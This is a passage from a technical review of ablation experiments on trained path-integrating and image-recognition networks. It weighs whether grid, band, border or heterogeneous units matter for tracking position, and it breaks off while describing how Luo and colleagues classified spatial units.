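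The experiment therefore compares units whose maps have particular shapes with units whose maps have any other shape. Many heterogeneous units may be strongly selective for position, like the patchy units used as a control in DeepMind's agent. If so, strongly selective units could matter a great deal as a class without the comparison showing any difference. Ranking the same units by spatial information, which doesn't assume any shape, would have tested selectivity more directly.

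### The case for a continuum

To support their view, Nayebi and colleagues compared models besides running the ablations. They tested the trained UGRNN against a simpler model of the cortex that consists mostly of grid-like units. The UGRNN predicted the mouse cells better, and its advantage was larger for heterogeneous cells than for grid cells. Across architectures, networks that path-integrated more accurately tended to predict the mouse cells better (a correlation of 0.73). Path-integration accuracy was less strongly correlated with a realistic distribution of grid scores (0.42).

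These correlations are reasonable evidence that a good model of this cortex needs more than grid units, but weak evidence about which units any one network uses. A feature such as gating could improve both accuracy and resemblance to the mouse cortex even if the heterogeneous units play no special role.

Nayebi and colleagues conclude that grid, border and heterogeneous cells form a continuum within one network. They reject the idea that heterogeneous cells are a separate class with its own function, and suggest that researchers spend less effort on finding cleanly tuned cells. The ablations fit this view, since importance did not jump sharply across a threshold. However, the ablations did so little damage that they would probably have missed a moderate jump.

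They are not convinced that the cortex is simply a UGRNN of this kind, and they suspect that matching recordings from a bare arena is too easy a test. They doubt that the network would cope with corridors and loops, informative landmarks or rewards that change over time, and they recommend recording from mice in more complex surroundings. In the 2025 talk, Nayebi went further than the paper, saying that grid cells are "not more functionally relevant for navigation". The paper's evidence supports the more cautious claim that they may not be.

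### Later tests

Nayebi and colleagues hoped that someone would test the prediction with a targeted knockout in animals. No experiment appears to have compared knocking out grid cells with knocking out an equal number of heterogeneous cells. The closest experiment that Dorrell and Whittington describe disrupted grid cells while sparing other spatial cells, which impaired path integration, but it did not include a matching disruption of heterogeneous cells.

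Work on networks has gone further by splitting up the heterogeneous group. Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, sorted the units of a trained path integrator by their rate maps and cut the connections between groups. They concluded that band units first receive information about the agent's velocity, that band and grid units carry out path integration together, and that grid units then output the position. Striped rate maps shouldn't score highly as grids, so the 2021 experiment would have counted most band units as heterogeneous, along with units that may play no part in path integration. If band units matter as much as Chu and colleagues suggest, averaging over random heterogeneous units would have diluted their effect.

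Grid units can have the role that Chu and colleagues give them even though a network can lose all of them in its intermediate layer and still estimate its position. The two results seem to conflict, but they come from different tests. Cutting connections traces the route that information normally takes in one network, while the ablations by Nayebi and colleagues show how well a different, very wide network performs when part of a late layer is missing. The code and the trained UGRNN are publicly available, so other researchers could settle part of this by ablating the recurrent layer and treating band units as a separate group.

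## Pruning a path integrator: a band-like population matters, high grid scores do not

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) come close to that test in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*. They removed units from the recurrent layer of a trained path integrator, the layer that holds the network's memory of position. Removing one population of band-like units impaired path integration far more than removing the units with the highest grid scores.

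The network follows the standard design, with 4,096 recurrent units and 512 place-cell outputs. Schøyen and colleagues trained it in three environments. The room was the same 2.2-metre-wide square in all three, but the place-cell centres were at different random positions. This imitates how a rat's place cells change their firing locations when it enters a new room. The network had to learn three mappings between place-cell activity and position, while the rules of movement stayed the same.

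### Finding the toroidal units

Schøyen and colleagues grouped units by the symmetry of their rate maps, whereas most ablation experiments rank units by a score and remove the top-ranked ones. They set aside 954 units that were inactive everywhere and 11 that were very active but only weakly tuned to position. For each of the remaining 3,131 units, they cut a disc out of the rate map, rotated it in 360 small steps, and recorded how well it matched the original at each step. A clustering algorithm then sorted the units into 18 groups according to how their match scores varied with rotation.

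Three of the groups contained band units, with stripes running in three directions about 60 degrees apart. Schøyen and colleagues combined these groups by hand into one population of 604 units, about 15 per cent of the layer. At any position in the room, the activities of these units define a point in a space with 604 dimensions. The points for all positions formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Schøyen and colleagues checked the shape with persistent homology, a method that finds holes in a cloud of points and measures how robust each hole is. A torus has two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, and encloses one cavity.

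For comparison, Schøyen and colleagues ranked the layer's units by grid score, summed over the three environments, and took the top 604. Only 56 units belong to both sets. Two unrelated sets of this size would share about 89 units (604 × 604 ÷ 4,096), and they put the probability of such a small overlap at roughly 1 in 10,000. The gap is probably larger, because silent units can't score highly. Both sets must therefore come almost entirely from the 3,131 active units, which raises the expected overlap to about 117. However, the method makes a small overlap likely, because it sorts units by rotational symmetry, and striped and hexagonal maps have different symmetries.

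### How activity on a torus keeps track of position

Consider a set of band units whose stripes run north to south and repeat every 80 centimetres. The units differ only in how far their stripes are shifted to the east. As the agent walks east, the units become active one after another, and after 80 centimetres the first one is active again. If we arrange the units in a ring according to their shifts, the active group moves around the ring like the hand of a clock. The angle of the hand is

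$$\varphi = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x} \pmod{2\pi},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the agent's position, $\lambda$ is the distance between stripes, and $\mathbf{k}$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing across the stripes. A step $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ turns the hand by

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x}.$$

The turn depends on the step but not on where the agent is. A 20-centimetre step east always moves the activity a quarter of the way around the ring, so the same connections can update the activity everywhere in the room. Neuroscientists call such a circuit a ring attractor. Connections among the units keep one group active at a time, and the velocity input moves the activity around the ring.

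One ring records movement along only one axis, so its angle doesn't change when the agent walks at right angles to that axis. A second set of band units, with stripes in another direction, adds a second angle. Together, the two angles specify a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One angle gives the position around the doughnut's hole, and the other gives the position around its tube. As the agent moves through the room, the point moves over this surface.

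The network has stripes in three directions, but the third adds no new dimension. Suppose the three sets respond to movement at 0, 60 and 120 degrees anticlockwise from east, all with stripes 80 centimetres apart. A 20-centimetre step east turns the first angle by 90 degrees. The same step covers 10 centimetres forwards along the 60-degree direction and 10 centimetres backwards along the 120-degree direction, so the second angle turns by 45 degrees and the third by −45 degrees. The change in the second angle is always the sum of the changes in the other two, so any two angles determine the third. The joint activity therefore stays on a two-dimensional surface, and the extra set provides some redundancy if one set loses units.

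No single band unit can track position. When a unit falls silent, the agent may have moved east or west, and only the activity of the unit's neighbours on the ring shows which. To track position from one step to the next, the network needs a population of units with many different shifts, in at least two directions. This suggests that the network should keep working after losing a few of these units but fail once the gaps in the rings become too wide.

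A point on the torus does not fully specify the agent's location, because both angles repeat at regular intervals across space. Schøyen and colleagues measured a spacing of about 84 centimetres for the units with high grid scores. If the toroidal units have a similar spacing, each point on the torus corresponds to several places in a room 2.2 metres wide, and other units must encode which of those places the agent is in.

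### Why a toroidal unit can have a low grid score

Schøyen and colleagues defined the grid score as a pattern's correlation with itself after a 60-degree rotation minus its correlation after a 90-degree rotation. A striped pattern matches itself after a 180-degree rotation but poorly after 60 or 90 degrees, so its grid score is low even if the unit is sharply tuned to position along one axis.

A hexagonal map can come from the same torus. Schøyen and colleagues used a standard formula to make idealised grid units for comparison:

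$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \max\!\left(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\!\left[\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,\mathbf{k}_j\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_0)\right]\right).$$

Each cosine is one of the three sets of stripes that add up to a hexagonal lattice, and $\mathbf{x}_0$ shifts the whole pattern. A unit could therefore get a hexagonal map just by summing the activity of band units in three directions, without helping to update the position.

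This fits the later finding by Chu and colleagues that velocity information reaches band units first and that grid units pass the position on. Dorrell and Whittington interpret that finding to mean that the network splits a two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional problems, which band units solve with ring attractors. Grid units then form from the band units because the place-cell targets encourage hexagonal patterns.

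In other systems, the hexagonal units themselves form the torus. Recordings from rats show that the joint activity of grid cells in one module traces a torus. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) describes a recurrent network that started from a point on a torus and updated that point with each movement. Its training objective favoured codes in which equal steps through space produce equal changes in activity, and the network developed hexagonal units. Whether the toroidal units have hexagonal maps therefore depends on how a network is built and trained, so selecting units by grid score will find them in some networks and miss them in others.

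### What pruning did

Schøyen and colleagues pruned a unit by setting all its incoming weights from the velocity input and other recurrent units to zero. The units have no bias term, so a pruned unit has zero activity at every step after the start. They removed ten units at a time in random order from either the 604 toroidal units, the 604 units with the highest grid scores, or the whole layer. After each removal, they measured the decoding error at step 20, the last step of the path, when errors have had the most time to build up. They averaged each measurement over batches of 200 paths from all three environments. They repeated the procedure 30 times and reported the median.

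Pruning units with high grid scores raised the error about as much as pruning random units, while pruning toroidal units raised it much faster. Removing 50 toroidal units left the torus in place but made one of its holes less distinct. After 200 were removed, the torus had broken down and the network had lost almost all its ability to path-integrate. Removing 200 random units left the torus intact.

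The effect is large for a lesion of 200 units, which is only 5 per cent of the layer. Nayebi and colleagues removed up to 41 per cent of a layer with little effect, but that layer was downstream of the network's memory. The result is also hard to explain as a lucky choice of cluster, because Schøyen and colleagues pruned each of the 18 clusters, and apart from the band-like ones only two had a marked effect.

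The evidence that grid units are unimportant is weaker, because both comparison sets mixed units of different importance. A random 200 units from the whole layer include about 47 silent units, whose removal should change little, and about 30 toroidal ones. A random 200 from the high-scoring set include few if any silent units and only about 19 toroidal ones. Pruning high-scoring units therefore removed more active units but fewer toroidal ones, which matter most. The error still rose about as much as it did when units were pruned from the whole layer, so the other high-scoring units probably contribute something.

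Schøyen and colleagues removed units at random from the 604 with the highest grid scores, instead of removing the highest-scoring units first. They chose 604 to match the size of the toroidal population. The first 50 units removed were therefore not the 50 most grid-like, and some of the 604 may be only slightly grid-like. A small group of very regular grid units could have mattered more than the average shows. The experiment supports the claim that high-scoring units are much less important than toroidal ones, but not the stronger claim that they play no part in path integration.

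Schøyen and colleagues conclude that the torus carries out path integration. Performance collapsed as the torus did, which supports this. However, removing a third of any important population would probably both distort the shape of its joint activity and harm performance. The groups also weren't matched for average activity or connection strength, so the toroidal units might have mattered partly because they were more active. A stronger test would shift the activity to a different point on the torus and check whether the network's position estimate moved by the corresponding distance.

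The results from the three environments provide a different kind of support. The joint activity of the toroidal units traced a torus in all three. Between environments, their stripes rotated by less than two degrees on average, and where their maps shifted, they mostly shifted together. One would expect this if the network used the same rings each time with a different starting angle. The high-scoring units also shifted somewhat together, but their joint activity formed no simple shape.

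The reuse had limits. When Schøyen and colleagues trained networks in 10 or 50 environments, the spatial patterns became fainter and the decoding error stayed high for longer, even with proportionally more training. They found no simple shape in the joint activity of the network with 10 environments. They suspect that a single linear layer can't translate so many random place-cell arrangements into starting points on one torus. The torus result is therefore limited to a network trained in a few environments on short paths, about 40 centimetres long at the simulated speeds.

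The experiment also provides little evidence about weakly tuned units. Band units are strongly spatially selective, so the pruning shows that one kind of selectivity predicted importance better than another. Schøyen and colleagues left the 11 very active, weakly tuned units out of the clusters and never pruned them as a group, so the experiment could not reveal whether a few units with high, steady activity are essential to the rest of the layer.

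### Border-like units and the readout of place

The two other clusters that mattered contained units resembling border cells. Schøyen and colleagues didn't pursue these clusters because they were small, but suggest that border-like units might help form the place-cell outputs, correct errors near walls, or keep the network's activity stable. Such units could also help determine which of several places a point on the torus represents, since activity in a unit that fires only along the west wall rules out the other candidates.

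Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid units help translate the network's state into place-cell activity. They removed 100 units and measured the error at every step rather than only the last. When the removed units were grid-like, the error was almost the same throughout the path. Removing units that help update the position should add a little error at each step, so the total should grow along the path, whereas removing units that only help with the translation should add about as much error at step 2 as at step 20. The flat error curve therefore favours the translation role, although slow drift might not show within 20 steps.

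This account agrees with Chu and colleagues, who place grid units at the output end of the pathway. But it does not explain why Sorscher's group found that removing high-scoring units badly damaged a network of nearly the same design.

### Whether the task requires grid units

Pruning shows which units a trained network uses, but not whether the task requires them. A network may depend heavily on its grid units even though other networks do equally well without any. Schøyen and colleagues blur this distinction when they take the emergence of grid units during training as a sign that optimal path integration needs them.

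The best evidence on the task itself comes from *No Free Lunch*, in which Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the type of recurrent layer, the activation function, the training algorithm and the form of the output. They counted a network as successful if its position error was under 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid units if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks learned the task, but few passed this lenient test for grids, even though the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

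Whether grid units appeared depended mostly on the form of the output. Networks that had to output coordinates, or place-cell activity shaped like a plain bump, learned to track position without developing grid units. Grid units appeared when each target was a narrow bump minus a broader one, but only for some widths and relative heights. For one version of this target, Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks within the range where theory predicted grids. Only one matched the grid scores of the best-known training setup, and two others with the same settings as that network but different random starting weights did not. When the targets were made more realistic by giving each place cell several active spots of different sizes, networks still learned the task with low error, but the grid units disappeared.

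Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) disputed the claim that grid units are so fragile in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) summarized the main points of that reply and answered them in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Sorscher's group argued that its earlier theory already explained which targets produce grids. It also showed that grids survived when the target's width varied between 11 and 13 centimetres, and it released code that produced lattices from plain bumps.

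In response, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their test over widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, using networks as large as those in the reply, and again found that grid units appeared at some widths but not others. They also found that the new code produced square lattices instead of hexagonal ones. Its network was more complex, and dropout silenced half the units in the relevant layer during training. When they reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network path-integrated as well as before.

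The two groups disagree mainly about how wide the range of grid-producing settings is. Dorrell and Whittington don't think a narrow range refutes a theory of grid cells, since the brain might operate within it. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of the brain, but it doesn't show that the task requires grid units. Networks outside the range track position well, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that the grid-producing target doesn't improve path integration. A 10-centimetre pass mark could miss small differences in accuracy, but the networks that meet it without grid units are strong evidence that the task can be done without them.

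A more recent network, trained differently, supports the same conclusion. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 500 recurrent units and 100 outputs in six environments of different shapes. They did not give it the starting position of each path or specify what the outputs should look like. A fixed formula located the centre of each output unit's activity and estimated the agent's position as an average of those centres, weighted by each unit's activity. The outputs came to resemble place cells and the most active recurrent units resembled border cells, but no grid units appeared.

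Besides integrating its path, this network had to work out where it was from the limits that walls placed on the agent's movement, and it could use the walls again later to correct its estimate. Good correction would reduce the need for accurate integration between walls, so border units may be especially useful here. Pettersen and colleagues conclude from the missing grid units that other spatial units can support path integration and that grid cells may have additional functions, not that animals do without grid cells.

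Grid units can also emerge when no designer specifies place-cell targets. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 2,048 units to predict its next sensory input from noisy, partly hidden observations and its own movements. It developed 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like ones, which weakens the suspicion that hexagonal grids always come from hand-made targets. But the grids depended on a design choice borrowed from biology, the rule that each unit must either excite all the units it connects to or inhibit all of them. Without this rule, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3.

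The pruning result likewise shows that one network came to rely on a band-like torus, but it gives no reason to think that every path integrator needs one. Schøyen and colleagues used the target shape that tends to produce grids, and they expect the torus to be sensitive to the same settings. Pettersen's network integrated paths using border-like units.

### The case for grids as an efficient code

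Dorrell and Whittington defend grid cells without claiming that path integration is impossible without them. They argue that grids are the most efficient code for position that also allows path integration. To make this precise, they require that the code $g$ satisfy

$$g(\mathbf{x}+\Delta\mathbf{x}) = W(\Delta\mathbf{x})\,g(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every position } \mathbf{x}.$$

For each step $\Delta\mathbf{x}$, one matrix $W$ must turn the code for any position into the code for the position $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ away. The search for the best code with limited, non-negative activity was then run with and without this requirement, using two measures of quality. The linear measure keeps increasing as a code further separates positions that are already easy to tell apart, while the nonlinear one levels off for those positions and increases when the code better separates positions that are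 still easy to confuse.

| Best code when neurons are scarce | Linear measure | Nonlinear measure |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration required | Place cells with one active spot | Place cells with several scattered spots |
| Path integration required | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

The lower row applies to grid cells. The firing patterns of grid cells in one module all repeat at the same distances, so the whole module cannot distinguish positions separated by those distances. This is wasteful if the only aim is to represent position, but it is useful when the animal must update its estimate of its position, because the same update rule works everywhere.

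But sets of band units also allow such a rule, because the units in each set have the same striped map, shifted by different amounts. The need for a simple updating rule therefore explains why a network would develop families of shifted maps, but not why the maps should be hexagonal. In Dorrell and Whittington's account, hexagonal maps arise when the network must also code position accurately and limit its activity.

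The table also holds only when neurons are scarce. Dorrell and Whittington found that ordinary place cells were the best code in every case when there were more neurons than positions to distinguish. The network that Schøyen and colleagues pruned had 4,096 recurrent units for one small room and reported positions through 512 place-cell outputs. There is therefore little reason to expect that a shortage of units made this network depend on grids, although the penalty on its weights may have limited its capacity in other ways.

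Dorrell and Whittington accept that these trained networks can path-integrate without their grid units, and consider this an unsolved puzzle. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, grid cells do the integrating. They excite other cells that fire in a grid pattern but also depend on the direction of movement, and those cells excite grid cells whose maps are shifted one step in that direction. Estimates of the connections between real cells match this model. In a 2026 response to reviewers, Dorrell and Whittington conceded that they had overstated the evidence from disrupting grid cells in animals, though they still consider path integration the best explanation of grid cells. If they are right about the circuit, the brain and the standard recurrent network track position in different ways, and pruning the network cannot show which cells an animal needs.

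## One agent or two: the same scores predict damage in one network and not in another

Schøyen and colleagues pruned a single network, so their result doesn't show whether a score that predicts a unit's importance in one task would also do so in another. Redman and colleagues trained five recurrent networks to track one moving agent and five to track two agents at once, then removed the units with the highest grid, border or band scores. This nearly always did more damage than removing random units in the one-agent networks, but usually did not in the two-agent networks.

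### Tracking two agents

The one-agent networks follow the standard design, with 4,096 recurrent units. The two-agent networks have the same layers but receive a direction and a speed for each agent. Each output unit's target is the sum of the activities its place cell would have for each agent alone, so the output layer should show two bumps. Like the one-agent targets, these sums average zero over the room. Redman and colleagues kept this property because Sorscher's theory of grid units relies on it, and they didn't want the choice of target to cause a loss of grids.

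The decoder takes the six most active outputs, sorts their place-cell centres into two clusters, and uses the middle of each cluster as the estimate of one agent's position. If the estimates are off by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the decoding error is $\sqrt{e_1^2+e_2^2}$, so two misses of 7 centimetres count as an error of 9.9. Nearly half of the 5,000 test paths had an error under 10 centimetres, the usual pass threshold for one agent.

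The task seems ambiguous because a network's starting activity comes from the place-cell activities at the start of the path, and by Redman and colleagues' description these are also sums. They encode the two agents' positions, but not which agent is at which position. When the first agent moves east, the network can't reliably determine which bump to shift. The short paths limit the error from a mix-up, but the ambiguity may be one reason two-agent errors are larger than one-agent errors.

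Without further training, the two-agent networks could also track a single agent to within 10 centimetres, while the one-agent networks were off by about a metre when given two agents. Part of that error was unavoidable. Redman and colleagues adapted the one-agent networks by duplicating their input weights, so the recurrent layer received only the sum of the two agents' movement signals and could not separate them. In a better test, they retrained every weight except the recurrent ones. The error stayed high, which suggests that the recurrent connections themselves don't suit two agents.

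### How the units changed

Units in the two-agent networks had lower grid scores and higher border and band scores than units in the one-agent networks. Many of the most grid-like units had honeycomb patterns instead of separate spots on a lattice. The best border and band units had cleaner maps than those in the one-agent networks, which also showed some grid structure. All five two-agent networks had these features. The joint activity of units in the one-agent networks was consistent with a torus, but the two-agent networks showed no clear sign of one.

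One-agent networks half the size of the two-agent ones still developed different units from them, so the difference probably doesn't arise just because a two-agent network has only half its units available for each agent. The drop in grid scores and rise in border scores also persisted when Redman and colleagues trained networks with 100 times the penalty on large weights.

The band score is new, so its formula needs a closer look. For a rate map $X$, it is

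$$\text{band score} = \max_{k_x,\,k_y}\ \operatorname{corr}\big[X,\ S(k_x,k_y)\big],$$

where $S$ is a regular wave pattern and the two frequencies, one for each side of the room, run from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The published formula doesn't try different shifts of the wave. Stripes that lie a quarter of a spacing away from the template hardly correlate with it, however clean they are. If each template is a simple set of stripes, the formula also covers only half of the possible slopes, because neither frequency can be negative. A path integrator built on band units needs stripes with many shifts and at least two directions, so the score probably misses some of them.

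### The ablations

Redman and colleagues removed the top 5 to 25 per cent of units by each score, or about 205 to 1,024 units. At each level, they compared the errors from five targeted ablations (one per network) with those from 50 random ablations (ten per network). They ranked all 55 errors together and used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether the targeted ablations ranked higher than expected by chance.

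The errors appear only in plots, but the p-values can be converted into effect sizes. Pairing each of the five targeted ablations with each of the 50 random ones gives 250 pairs, and each p-value corresponds to the share of these pairs in which the targeted ablation caused the larger error. A share of 50 per cent means no difference. The table gives these shares, in bold where the p-value is below 0.05.

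| Ranking used to choose units | 5% removed | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent: grid score | 67 | **90** | **87** | **98** | **80** |
| One agent: border score | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| One agent: band score | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Two agents: grid score | 19 | 35 | 22 | 22 | 16 or less |
| Two agents: border score | 60 | 22 | 70 | **80** | 32 |
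| Two agents: band score | **73** | **76** | 69 | 60 | 37 |
| Two agents: relative-position information | **88** | **90** | **83** | **91** | **87** |

In the one-agent networks, every border or band ablation did more damage than all 50 random ablations of the same size. Each comparison had a p-value of 0.00000029, the lowest this test can give with five errors against 50. Grid ablations also did more damage than random ones at every level except 5 per cent, though less consistently.

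These shares measure how often targeted ablations did more damage than random ones, so even a tiny difference would give 100 percent if it appeared every time. In the plots for the one-agent networks, the gap between targeted and random ablations is large enough that Redman and colleagues treat all three unit types as important. They describe the two-agent networks' extra sensitivity to border and band ablation as small.

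In the grid results for two agents, all five shares are below 50 per cent, so removing the most grid-like units tended to do *less* damage than removing random ones. These results were not significant, but Redman and colleagues tested only for greater damage. A test for less damage would have been significant at every level except 10 per cent.

In the two-agent networks, only three of the ten border and band comparisons were significant, and none would remain so after a standard correction for making ten comparisons. Border and band scores were higher in these networks than in the one-agent networks, but they were worse at identifying the units that mattered.

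Redman and colleagues conclude that the two-agent networks have a more distributed and robust representation. The results support "distributed" better than "robust". Even in a fragile network, targeted ablations may do no more damage than random ones if the random ones are already very damaging. To judge robustness, one would measure how much of its intact accuracy each network loses after ablation.

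The ablations also don't isolate grid, border and band units from one another, because a unit can rank in the top quarter on all three scores. Even the best border and band units in the one-agent networks had some grid structure. Some of the damage from grid ablation may therefore come from units that matter for other reasons. Removing units with high grid scores but low band scores would help to separate the effect of grid tuning from that of band tuning.

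### Ranking units by relative position

The rate maps behind the grid, border and band scores use only one agent's position and average over the other's. This can hide a unit that responds to both positions. For example, a unit might be active only when the agents are within 22 centimetres of each other in both the east–west and north–south directions. Its map for one agent would be almost flat, dipping near the walls because there is less room nearby for the other agent. It would count as poorly tuned on all the usual scores.

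Redman and colleagues therefore made a second set of maps, with axes showing the difference between the agents' positions:

$$\Delta x = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \Delta y = y_1 - y_2.$$

The imaginary unit would have one sharp patch in the middle of such a map. If the agents wander independently and visit the whole room evenly, they are that close about 3.6 per cent of the time, so the unit's spatial information would be $\log_2(1/0.036)$, or about 4.8 bits.

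The idea of changing the reference frame came from research on mice, whose grid cells can track position relative to a moving reward site. The two-agent networks had no grid units in the new frame, so the usual lattice hadn't simply shifted into different coordinates. Most units carried almost no information about relative position, but a few carried a lot, and many of these were most active when the agents were close together.

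Removing the units with the most information about relative position did more damage than removing random units at all five ablation levels, with p-values from 0.0005 to 0.007. Redman and colleagues report that it also did more damage than removing grid, border or band units. In this network, a score based on both agents' positions predicted which units were important, while scores based on one agent's position mostly did not.

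This may also explain the odd grid result. Units with high grid scores responded much the same way whatever the agents' relative position, so removing them would spare the relative-position units, while random ablation would remove a proportionate share of them. Border and band units did respond to relative position. One border unit, for example, was active when the agents were at opposite walls. This could explain why removing border or band units did more damage than random ablation at a few levels.

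The type of score changed along with the reference frame. Grid, border and band scores measure how well a unit's map matches a particular shape, whereas spatial information rises with any unevenness in the map. Redman and colleagues didn't report an ablation of the units with the most spatial information about one agent's position in the room. If that ablation did as much damage, the type of score would explain the result better than the reference frame. The comparison matters because this result is the strongest case in these experiments for measuring selectivity in coordinates that suit the task.

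Redman and colleagues also caution that the ranking depends on how often each relative position occurs. Two agents can be 10 centimetres apart almost anywhere in the room, but two metres apart only near opposite sides. This imbalance can raise the scores of units that respond at common relative positions, so the ranking probably favours units that are active when the agents are close.

Redman and colleagues expected these units to matter because nearby agents should be harder to tell apart. Intact networks performed well on paths where the agents stayed within 10 centimetres of each other on average, possibly because of these units. If so, removing the units should cause most of the damage on such paths. They report only the overall error, so this part of the explanation remains untested.

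*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives some independent support from a different kind of network, trained to predict the future states of an agent and its partner. Some of its units responded to the distance between the two, and silencing 20 of these units harmed the network's predictions of that distance more than silencing 20 random units did. This test is easier to pass, because Fang and colleagues measured performance on the same quantity they had used to select the units, whereas Redman and colleagues selected units by relative position and measured the error in both agents' actual positions.

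### Why grid units mattered in one experiment and not the other

In Redman and colleagues' one-agent networks, removing units with high grid scores usually did more damage than removing random units. Schøyen and colleagues found that both did about the same damage in a network of the same size and basic design. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ.

| | Redman and colleagues, one agent | Schøyen and colleagues |
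|---|---|---|
| Rooms used in training | One | Three |
| Strength of the weight penalty | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Weights set to zero | Recurrent weights into and out of the unit | Recurrent and velocity weights into the unit |
| Grid units removed | The top 205 to 1,024 | Up to about 360, drawn at random from the top 604 |
| Basis of the grid score | Five rotation angles, one room | Two rotation angles, summed over three rooms |
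| Networks tested | Five | One |
| Comparison with random removal | Significance test | Median error curves, no significance test |

Neither group repeated the grid ablation after varying any of these features. Redman and colleagues trained some networks with the stronger penalty and compared their scores and decoding errors, but reported no ablations of those networks. Schøyen and colleagues trained networks in one, three, ten and 50 rooms, but reported pruning only for the three-room network.

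The number of units removed may account for much of the disagreement. Redman and colleagues found no significant effect of grid ablation at 205 units and first saw one at 410, more than Schøyen and colleagues removed. The results may therefore not conflict over the range both experiments covered. The lack of a clear effect at 205 is still surprising, because Redman and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units first, while Schøyen and colleagues removed them together with lower-scoring ones.

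The way of disconnecting units could matter too. By the formula that Redman and colleagues give, an ablated unit loses its recurrent connections but keeps its velocity input and its connections to the place-cell outputs. Its activity becomes

$$r_i(t+1) = \max\big(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}(t)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds the unit's velocity weights and $\mathbf{u}(t)$ is the current movement. The unit no longer carries a memory of position, but it can still send a signal about the latest movement to the outputs. The damage then depends partly on how strongly movement drives the unit and how strongly the unit drives the outputs. Schøyen and colleagues also cut the velocity weights, which leaves a pruned unit silent after the start of the path.

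This difference could make grid units look more important in Redman and colleagues' experiment. Chu and colleagues found that grid units pass position information to the outputs in their one-agent network. If grid units in Redman and colleagues' networks also have strong output connections, a disconnected grid unit would disturb the position estimate more than a typical randomly chosen unit that was also disconnected. The same problem could affect the other ablations in their study, including the one based on relative position. Silencing the units completely would show how much of the damage comes from these leftover signals.

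The weight penalty alone is a less likely explanation. Sorscher's group found severe damage from removing high-scoring grid units, and Schøyen and colleagues copied that group's settings, including the stronger penalty. The number of rooms is a better candidate, because Sorscher's network learned only one. A unit can have a hexagonal map in one room and an irregular map in another, so a grid score summed over three rooms may be less informative about what the unit does in any one of them.

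The two experiments agree more closely about the other types, since band-like and border-like units mattered in both. Chu and colleagues found that velocity information reaches band units first, which is one reason to expect band units to matter in this kind of network, but it doesn't explain why border units matter.

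## Image-recognition networks: position can be read out without the most selective units

The networks in the experiments so far learned to track a position or reach a goal, so we would expect some of their units to depend on position. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, found many spatially selective units both in networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs and in untrained networks with random weights. They then left the most selective units out of their recordings and trained a new decoder on the rest. It located the agent about as well as a decoder trained without the same number of randomly chosen units. Luo and colleagues conclude that spatially selective units are superfluous to spatial cognition, a much stronger claim than this test can support.

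### Reading position from pictures of a room

Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory with a square area in which a simulated agent could stand at 289 positions, arranged in a 17 by 17 grid. At each position they took 24 pictures in directions 15 degrees apart, for a total of 6,936. They passed the pictures one at a time through image-recognition networks and recorded the activity in several layers. The networks have no memory and receive no information about movement, so they cannot track position by path integration.

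Luo and colleagues tested three network designs, each after training on object recognition and again with random weights. Two were convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the third was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them.

The decoder is a linear regression. From the activities $\mathbf{a}$ of one layer, it computes

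$$\hat{\mathbf{t}} = W\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{t}}$ holds estimates of the agent's two coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. Fitting the decoder means choosing $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, while the network itself stays fixed. In the main comparison between networks, Luo and colleagues fitted the decoder to pictures from 30 per cent of the positions, about 87 of them, and tested it on the others.

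Position error is measured as a fraction of the area's width, and an error of 0.05 is slightly less than the distance between neighbouring positions. A decoder that always guessed the centre of the area would be off by about 0.4 on average. Decoding from every network, trained or untrained, gave far smaller errors. In VGG-16, later layers generally gave smaller errors than early ones, and the trained version did better than the untrained one.

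Position can be decoded from a random network mostly because of how the pictures change as the agent moves. A small step changes the agent's view only a little, and random weights turn similar pictures into similar activity, so a layer's activity also changes gradually with position. The layers are also very large. The last convolutional block of VGG-16 outputs 25,088 numbers per picture (512 filters at 49 places in the picture), and the decoder had only about 2,100 pictures to fit. With so many inputs, a linear decoder can capture almost any gradual relationship between activity and position.

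Luo and colleagues find the untrained transformer especially striking because it has no convolutional layers to preserve the layout of the picture. But it still has some structure, since it applies the same weights to every patch. A more serious problem is that neither of their baselines, guessing at random and answering with the centre, uses the picture. A decoder trained on the raw pixels would show how much position information was already in the pictures. Without that comparison, the result could mean that complex networks produce spatial information, or only that they don't destroy it.

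### Which units counted as spatial

In this experiment a unit is one filter at one place in the picture, so each channel supplies many units. Luo and colleagues classified the units by criteria from earlier work:

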